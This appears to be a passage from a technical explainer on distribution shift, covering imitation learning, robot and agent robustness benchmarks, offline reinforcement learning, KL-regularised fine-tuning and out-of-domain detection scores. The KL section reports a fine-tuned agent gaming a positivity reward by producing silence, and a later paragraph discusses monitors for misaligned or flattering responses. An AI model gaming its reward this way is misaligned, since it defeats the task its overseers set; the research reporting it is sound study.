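Here ε is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

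To see why, compare a run in which the learner acts for t steps before the expert takes over with one in which the expert takes over a step earlier. The runs differ only in who acts at step t, so the extra loss is at most u times the chance that the learner and expert disagree there. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone takes T such changes, which together add at most uTε.

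If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and the same 1% error rate over 100 steps gives a bound of 1 mistake. But if a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

Ross and colleagues' method for reaching the linear bound is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
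3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it and repeat.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the collected states. The figure of 1 mistake therefore assumes that one model can be right 99% of the time, even in the difficult states that earlier versions reached.

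*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that fix software bugs. The researchers found that a student model's trajectories moved further from its expert's as the task went on. They let the student work for a random number of turns, up to 30, before a stronger model took over. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. They trained the student only on the expert's part of each successful run. In relative terms, this solved 14% more problems than plain imitation for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% more for a 32-billion-parameter one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

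Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, instead chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn. They recorded the teacher's preferred action on every turn and gradually let the student act more often. Their 4B model solved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified and their 8B model 29.8%. The best alternative, in which the student acted alone and learned from the teacher's token probabilities, reached 23.4% and 26.2%.

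These gains are small compared with the difference between 100 mistakes and 1. One likely reason is that agents can undo many of their errors, so plain imitation rarely comes close to its worst case. Another is that the teachers also fail at many of the tasks.

Disagreement-regularised imitation needs only the original demonstrations, whereas DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. Developers train several copies of the learner on the demonstrations and measure how much the copies' predictions differ in each state. They then use reinforcement learning to penalise actions on which the copies disagree, which encourages the learner to return to states that the demonstrations cover. The method relies on the copies disagreeing more in states the demonstrations don't cover, just as models from the same pipeline disagreed more often on unusual images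 in D'Amour and colleagues' seed experiment. It fails if all the copies make the same mistake, which is plausible when they share an architecture and pretraining.

### Robots in slightly altered scenes

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually fine-tune them on demonstrations, and many report success rates above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The LIBERO test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions.

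In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and tested ten models. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for four of them.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
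| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance more than almost any other change. This is unsurprising given the argument about compounding errors, because an arm that starts in an unfamiliar pose is off the expert's path before it has made any mistake.

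The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task. In training, the model could ignore the instruction without making more errors, because the scene was enough to identify the task.

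Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found much the same. Their robots reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and carried out the usual task even when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the target object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with moved objects, it still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models always failed.

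More varied training data help with some kinds of change more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when camera viewpoints were changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when starting poses were changed.

Models from 2026 are considerably more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials and, without further training, in 80.03% of the altered trials in LIBERO-Plus. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to what it observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. It scored 98.3% with changed lighting, 69.7% with changed viewpoints and 66.0% with changed starting poses, the last two still being its weakest categories.

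The size of the change matters too. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests models at three levels of severity. For GR00T-N1.7, success fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors in the measured position of the robot's hand grew. But when distracting objects were added, success rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the most severe. Visible clutter is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot has left the domain it can handle.

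### Software agents in new environments

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts during training, so it learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, but only in its training environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in one of five text-based environments at a time and tested it in all five. The environments are WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, which requires a search engine; TextCraft, where the agent makes items as in the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The table shows average scores out of 100.

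| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The agents generalised well within an environment they had trained in. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. But the average gain was only 3.4 points in environments they hadn't trained in, and five of the twenty scores fell.

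The largest drop, from 28.6 to 10.3, was on WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 47.1, apparently because the agent had learned to search for a few key details instead of pasting in the whole request. A habit that works in one environment can help or hurt in another, and the score in the training environment doesn't predict which.

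*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found more losses than gains. The study started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a little WebShop training. Further training on WebShop reduced the model's success rate on ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, reduced its success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%.

Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant details, such as a wall being blue, to the environment's descriptions in about half the training runs. The two reduced rates were then 17.8% and 24.8%, still below where they started. Performance in the training environment didn't decline. The added text presumably made it harder for the agent to rely on the exact form of the descriptions. But the WebShop-trained model's success on Sokoban fell from 12.8% to 11.0%.

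### Values for actions nobody has tried

Letting an agent learn by trial and error can be slow or dangerous, so developers sometimes train it on a fixed record of past actions and rewards. This is called offline reinforcement learning, and its aim is to find better actions than those in the record. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, training moves the estimate towards

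r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. But some of these actions may never occur in the record. No reward constrains their values, which depend on how the network extrapolates.

Suppose the recorded action in s′ is worth 5, and the network estimates it correctly. Ten untried actions are each worth 4, but the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is estimated at 7. The agent then picks an action with this highest estimate and receives 4 instead of 5. This happens even though the errors average zero, because taking the maximum favours overestimates.

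The inflated value also spreads to earlier steps. With γ = 0.9, the previous step's target includes 6.3 instead of 4.5, so actions that lead to s′ look better than they are. An agent that could try the overvalued action would soon discover that it is worth 4, but in offline training the agent can't try it, so the estimate isn't corrected.

A support constraint restricts the maximum to actions that the recorded policy would have taken with reasonable probability. In the example, this leaves only the action worth 5. A pessimistic method keeps all the actions but lowers the values of poorly supported ones. Subtracting 3 from the value of each untried action leaves it at 4 or less, so the agent again prefers the recorded action. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, does this during training with a penalty that lowers high values in general and raises the values of recorded actions.

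Both remedies may exclude an untried action that is actually better. To use them, a developer also has to estimate what the recorded policy would do, or how uncertain a value is, from the same data. In a state unlike any in the record, that estimate is itself an extrapolation.

### When reward-seeking training exploits an imitator

Language-model developers often use a softer version of the support constraint. They fine-tune a model with rewards but limit KL(π‖β), the KL divergence of the new policy π from a base policy β that was trained to imitate people. This divergence is infinite if π ever takes an action impossible under β. Developers hope that an agent close to an imitator of people will not do anything people wouldn't do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this hope is misplaced in new situations.

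Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator can't be sure of this and gives it a probability of 1%. A new policy with the same probabilities as the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the person. A KL limit therefore constrains the agent only as well as the imitator rules out bad actions, and a careful imitator can rule out very little in an unfamiliar situation.

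Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator ξ, which combines all computable predictors and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The theorem concerns an unprecedented event E, meaning one that has not happened before in the agent's history. If E occurs at time t, then for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

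KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))] / log 2

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The terms are:

- KL(π‖ξ), the divergence over all the agent's remaining steps together, for the least favourable observations.
- K(U), the complexity of the utility function U that the agent maximises. It is small if U just adds up rewards.
- K(E), the complexity of the event. "The calendar reaches 2030" needs only a short program.
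- K(v ξ(h)), the complexity of the target value v multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the history h so far. The program that searches for π needs this number as an input.
- d, a small constant for the code that carries out the search.

The proof pairs each predictor in the mixture with a twin that behaves identically until E occurs and then seeks reward. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E can't change this ratio, just as examples between 0 and 1 couldn't separate the functions f and g. With Δ = 20, ξ gives the reward-seeking twins roughly a millionth of its weight. Reward-based training can amplify that small share, and doing so adds to the KL divergence only once, however long the agent then seeks reward.

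The bound doesn't directly depend on the amount of training data. More data can help only if it already includes the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event is more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so doubling the data doesn't let a developer safely loosen the limit by much.

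No real model is this ideal imitator, and the bound is weak if the event or the utility function takes a long program to describe. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned agents based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The reward, between 0 and 1, was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for a 256-token conversation.

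With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also replied with nothing, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth 0.5 each time. The agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used few nats. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

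A budget of 10 nats lets the agent settle on behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget is enough for an agent to steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the part of the argument about unprecedented events, and it includes only six trained agents, because the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

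It is fair to blame the reward for favouring silence, but developers add a KL limit because they expect rewards to have such flaws.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it:

ν(a) = min νᵢ(a)

Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The imitator then gives each action 0.1, the lowest probability that any model assigns it. The remaining 0.8 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. In familiar situations the models nearly agree, so it rarely asks.

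If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrator. Ordinary imitation lacks this guarantee. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so no policy within a finite KL limit can take that action. The demonstrator stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for dropping models is low enough. The chance of asking for help also tends to zero over time, though each request still takes a person's attention.

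Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. A group of separately trained models might serve as the set, much as in disagreement-regularised imitation. The guarantee would then require at least one of the models to be suitably cautious about every bad action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

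Another objection is that the method rules out good but unfamiliar means. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced. For example, a chess player can recognise a win even if it came from moves she would never have considered, but an agent limited to what she might do can't use those moves. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit could hold back a very capable system, and aim for a system that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

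A KL budget lets the agent improve somewhat on the demonstrator by consistently choosing good actions that the demonstrator takes only occasionally. But forty moves that the player would each choose one time in ten use up 40 × log 10, or about 92 nats. That is more than four times the budget with which the Mixtral agent learned to stay silent, so a limit loose enough for excellent chess could also permit a lot of unwanted behaviour. The help-seeking imitator makes a loose limit safer by excluding actions the demonstrator would never take, but it doesn't exclude bad actions that the demonstrator takes occasionally.

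## How can a system measure whether an input belongs to its domain?

Chemists had to answer this question well before developers began fine-tuning language models. Regulators use quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five kinds of information that should accompany a QSAR used for regulation. The third in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* is "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory note, this is needed because a QSAR can make reliable predictions only for certain structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action.

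Under OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), assessors should check each prediction as well as the model as a whole, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable result for a particular substance. If the substance is clearly outside the model's domain, they should normally disregard the prediction. If it is near the boundary, they should look at other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances.

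### Leverage

A QSAR describes each chemical by a few numbers, or descriptors. The simplest domain check asks whether each descriptor lies within the range found in the training set. A common alternative is leverage, which measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training set, relative to how spread out the set is. *Probing the origins of human acetylcholinesterase inhibition*, a QSAR study, gives the usual formula:

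h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The matrix X has one row for each training chemical, containing its descriptors and usually a 1 for the model's constant term. The vector x is the same row for the new chemical. In its guidance on the principles, OECD (2007) gives the usual warning threshold as

h* = 3p/n

where n is the number of training chemicals and p is the number of descriptors plus one. The average leverage in the training set is p/n, so the threshold is three times the average.

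With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Suppose ten training chemicals have descriptor values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Their mean is 8, the sum of squares is 270, and the threshold is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. Three new chemicals then give:

- For a value of 20, h = 0.1 + 144/270 = 0.63, so the check flags it.
- For a value of 17, h = 0.1 + 81/270 = 0.4, so the check accepts it, although it is outside the training range.
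- For a value of 8, h = 0.1, the lowest possible leverage, although the nearest training chemicals are 3 units away.

The OECD guidance gives a real example, a one-descriptor model that predicts how toxic certain chemicals are to the fathead minnow, a small fish. The model was trained on 86 chemicals, so the threshold is 6/86, or about 0.07. Two of eight test chemicals and six of the training chemicals exceeded it.

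Low leverage doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction. A chemical can have ordinary descriptor values and still contain a toxic group of atoms that no training chemical had. Some QSAR programs therefore also split each molecule into fragments and warn if they find an unknown one. The OECD recommends combining several methods, but the model then covers fewer chemicals because each must pass more checks.

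Domain checks for neural networks use similar measures of distance and density, but the network learns its own internal representation of each input instead of using descriptors the developer chose. Fine-tuning can change this representation.

### Confidence and energy

The cheapest scores use only the model's normal output. A classifier computes a logit zᵢ for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Its confidence is the largest of these:

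confidence = max e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A detector can treat inputs with low confidence as foreign. The energy score, which *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes, combines the same logits differently:

E = −T log Σ e^(zᵢ/T)

T is a constant, often 1. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, a classifier has a confidence of 94% and an energy of −4.07. Adding 5 to each logit lowers the energy to −9.07 but leaves the confidence at 94%, because confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size.

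Neither score is very reliable, because classifiers are often confident about foreign inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the confidence score accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average, and the energy score accepted over 60%.

A text generator has no fixed set of classes, so researchers often use the perplexity of its output instead. For an input x and an output y of L tokens, this is

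perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(yₗ | x, y₁ … yₗ₋₁))

It is high if the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it produced.

### Distance to the training examples

A network represents each text it processes as a long vector of numbers, called an embedding. A distance score measures how far the embedding of a new text is from those of the training examples.

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training embeddings as one cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

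d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new embedding. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training examples vary a lot. Leverage is nearly the same measure, because for a model with a constant term, h = 1/n + d²/(n − 1). If the training examples have class labels, a detector can compute the distance to each class's mean and use the smallest.

A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance from the input to the k-th closest training example. It can detect inputs that fall in gaps between training examples because it doesn't assume that the examples form a single cloud. In the leverage example, the chemical at 8 was 3 units from its nearest neighbour, while every training chemical had a neighbour 1 unit away.

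The following example shows how a nearest-neighbour check on a mathematics model might work. It uses embeddings with two coordinates to keep the arithmetic simple, although real embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

1. The system runs the model on a new word problem and reads the embedding from one of the last layers. Suppose it is (12, 5).
2. It divides the embedding by its length, 13, which gives (0.92, 0.38). This removes differences in overall size.
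3. It measures the distance to each stored training embedding. Suppose there are three, at (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). The distances are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.25.
4. It takes the k-th smallest distance. With k = 2, this is 0.25. Using the second neighbour means that one odd training example isn't enough to get a foreign text accepted.
5. It compares this distance with a threshold. The developer has already computed the same score for 20 held-out mathematics problems, and 19 of them scored 0.40 or less. A threshold of 0.40 therefore accepts 95% of them. The new problem scores 0.25, so the model answers it.

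Now suppose a request for a poem about rain has the embedding (−3, 4), which normalises to (−0.6, 0.8). Its second-nearest neighbour is 1.64 away, so the system abstains. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a convention, and the best threshold depends on how harmful it is to reject a familiar input or accept an unfamiliar one.

### How fine-tuning can spoil distance scores

A system could take the embeddings from the fine-tuned model, since that model will answer. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared embeddings from RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, with embeddings from fine-tuned versions of it. For most tests, the domain was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups sorted by topic.

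The table shows results for the Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning with standard classification training. The miss rate is the percentage of foreign texts that the detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar texts.

| Domain and foreign text | Pretrained: AUROC | Pretrained: miss rate | Fine-tuned: AUROC | Fine-tuned: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups; sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.981 | 8.7 |
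| 20 Newsgroups; sentence pairs testing inference (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.945 | 28.5 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB); sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.4 | 0.893 | 61.8 |
| Some news categories; other news categories | 0.550 | 93.9 | 0.877 | 46.7 |

The pretrained model detected foreign text better than the fine-tuned model whenever that text came from a different source. RoBERTa places each kind of text in its own compact cluster, so a foreign text is clearly far away. Fine-tuning breaks up the domain's cluster by teaching the model to separate the classes within it. A single pass through the data increased the average angle between the centres of the 20 Newsgroups topics from 1.5 to 91 degrees. The fine-tuned model tends to place a foreign text between the topics it most resembles, where it is harder to distinguish from the domain's own texts.

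Further training made detection worse. With one fine-tuning method, AUROC on the inference sentences fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten. The training data contain no out-of-domain texts, so the classification loss doesn't reward the model for keeping them separate.

The ranking reversed when both sets of texts were news and only the categories differed. The pretrained model placed all the news together, so its distances were barely better than guessing. Learning to distinguish the familiar categories also helped separate them from the new ones.

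The pretrained model can't classify the topics by itself, and training only a new output layer on it reached 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. But a developer could let the fine-tuned model answer and measure distances in a stored copy of the pretrained model, which requires an extra run of the pretrained model on each input. The explanation about clusters also comes from models that sort texts into classes. A model fine-tuned to write answers has no such classes to separate, so its embeddings may change differently.

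### Why likelihood alone fails

A language model also assigns a probability to every text, which seems to offer a more direct check. The probability of a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T is

p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) … p(x_T|x₁ … x_T₋₁)

If the model has learned the domain's distribution, foreign texts should presumably receive low probabilities.

Generative models often fail to give lower likelihoods to inputs from outside their training domain. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Nalisnick and co-workers found in 2018 that image generators trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of objects could give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of objects. Generators trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. This result, which researchers call a paradox, can occur even in a well-trained model.

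The likelihood of a single sequence doesn't measure how typical it is. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails. Yet 100 heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there is only one such sequence and there are trillions with 10 tails. A different coin that always lands heads would therefore produce data with a higher likelihood, under the first coin's probabilities, than almost anything the first coin produces.

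With text, length has a similar effect. Every token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long texts have tiny probabilities even if every word is easy to predict. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a familiar 200-token post an average probability of 0.2 (a geometric mean), and the tokens of a foreign 20-token sentence an average of only 0.05. The total probability is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for the post and 10⁻²⁶ for the sentence, so the foreign sentence seems more familiar when judged by total probability.

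Something very close to this happened when Zhang and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups posts as the domain and the much shorter review sentences of SST-2 as the foreign text. Likelihood scores from Llama-7B had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that in more than 99% of pairs of a post and a review sentence, the review sentence was scored as more likely to belong to the domain.

### The ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned likelihood

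Zhang and colleagues' solution is to divide by a second likelihood:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio means the text is foreign. In the invented example, suppose the base model gives the familiar post an average probability of 0.15 per token and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.2. The ratio is then (0.15/0.2)²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵. If the base model gives the foreign sentence 0.06 per token and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.05, the ratio is (0.06/0.05)²⁰, or about 38. The ratio is above 1 when the base model predicts the text better and below 1 when the fine-tuned model does, regardless of the text's length. Length still affects how far the ratio is from 1, so short texts provide weaker evidence.

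The ratio also has a theoretical justification. If a developer knew the distributions of both foreign and familiar texts, no test could catch more foreign texts than a likelihood ratio test with the same rate of false alarms. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Nobody knows the distribution of foreign texts, so the base model serves as a substitute. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that foreign texts are random strings of characters, which poorly describes what users type.

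The table gives Llama-7B's AUROC with 20 Newsgroups as the domain.

| Foreign text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs testing inference (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| News items (NewsCategory) | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

Reversing the likelihood score wouldn't work, because the reversed score would fail on the full film reviews, which are longer. Uppaal and colleagues' pretrained distances did almost as well as the ratio in these tests, with AUROCs of 0.990 to 1.000. Both methods are therefore nearly perfect at detecting text from a visibly different source.

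Near-OOD inputs were somewhat harder to detect. On two datasets of requests to voice assistants, the ratio still had an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.994. On CLINC150, a more varied set with 150 request types, it reached only 0.917, compared with 0.821 for likelihood alone. An earlier method that used the labels of the familiar request types scored 0.982, so a developer who has labels should use them.

The ratio can also be worse than likelihood if the foreign text isn't ordinary language. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B only on legitimate text messages and used it to detect spam, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866 and likelihood had 0.960. Spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which the base model also assigns low probability to. On Enron's emails, the ratio had 0.991 and likelihood had 0.721. Fine-tuning the base model on examples of spam raised the ratio's AUROC on text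 messages to 1.000, but this requires knowing in advance what the foreign inputs will look like.

### Scoring questions and answers

Specialised question-answering models were the hardest case. After the fine-tuned model drafted an answer, Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio for the question, the answer, both together, and the answer given the question. The table shows AUROCs for detecting yes/no questions from BoolQ, which includes the question about nuclear power plants.

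| Model and its domain | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| MetaMath-7B, MATH | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| law-chat-7B, legal cases | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| medicine-chat-7B, medical research | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

The paper recommends the ratio for the answer alone. It is the least erratic choice, but it was best only for the legal model and no better than guessing on GSM8K. Scoring the answer given the question worked best for mathematics but was far worse than guessing for law. A developer can't know which version to use without test questions from outside the model's domain.

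Even the best version for MetaMath would be of little practical use here, because a threshold that catches 95% of the BoolQ questions also flags 93% of the GSM8K problems. One likely reason is that MetaMath generated the answers being scored. Its reply about nuclear plants was a tidy worked solution, and MetaMath gives such text a high probability. The poor results for questions alone may be partly because MetaMath was trained to predict solutions but not questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same score was excellent (0.976) on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

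If a ratio works, the system doesn't have to refuse the questions it flags. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide whether the general or the specialised model should answer. Ideally, the nuclear question would then have gone to a general model.

### Which score works for which kind of shift?

No score was best in all the recent comparisons. *Text-ADBench* (2025) combined embeddings from large language models with eight detection methods and tested them on eight datasets. The nearest-neighbour score was best on average, but the best method varied by dataset. Neural-network detectors had no advantage over simpler ones.

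Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. They were concerned about a known failure in which such a model summarises CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". They also proposed a new score that, unlike the usual Mahalanobis method, doesn't average the embeddings of a text's tokens.

Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide what is unusual about the text. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens with embeddings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a foreign one has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so comparing the averages cannot distinguish the texts. AP-OOD learns several directions in the embedding space. For each direction, it gives more weight to the tokens whose embeddings point that way, then compares the weighted average with the same average for the training set.

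The table shows AUROCs for the summarisation model. The first three scores use the embeddings of the article, and the last two use the summary.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail news | Other news (Newsroom) | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.988 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
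| Nearest neighbour, summary | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.958 | 0.973 |
| Perplexity, summary | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 |

The ordinary distance scores were almost perfect at detecting chat dialogues, which look nothing like news. AP-OOD's advantage was largest for news from other publishers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance failed to flag 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD missed 13%. The researchers who ran the comparison also designed AP-OOD, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

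Perplexity was poor at detecting unfamiliar articles in summarization but competitive in translation. For a model that translated English into French, its average AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.715 for the Mahalanobis distance on the output and 0.774 for AP-OOD. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the source sentence largely determines its translation, so if the model is uncertain, the sentence is probably unfamiliar. An article has many good summaries, so a model can be uncertain about the next word even when the article is familiar. No score did well in translation overall. On one set of news text, the best AUROC was 0.71, from the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Every other score was below 0.65.

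These models are small by current standards. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) uses models closer in size to those in use today, the largest with at least 32 billion parameters. It combines domain scores with guard models, which are trained to flag harmful or misaligned responses, to help catch unfamiliar kinds of failure. Perplexity worked well when many tokens in a response were unusual, as in overly flattering replies. The Mahalanobis distance seemed to work best when the responses formed a visibly separate group in the guard model's activations. Adding either score or both consistently increased the share of misaligned responses that the system caught.

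By themselves, such scores are much weaker at detecting harmful text. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), a nearest-neighbour score reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on toxicity tests, but its FPR95 was above 80% in every test. The energy score performed close to chance. A toxic comment can have the same subject and mostly the same words as a harmless one, so it may not be far from it in the embedding space.

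Some good results in these comparisons may come from length alone. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores on inputs to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, then repeated the comparison using only foreign and familiar texts of similar length. One score's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530, which is close to chance, because its earlier result had depended on the difference in length between spam and normal messages. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828 on the same data, so matching the lengths also changed which score looked best.

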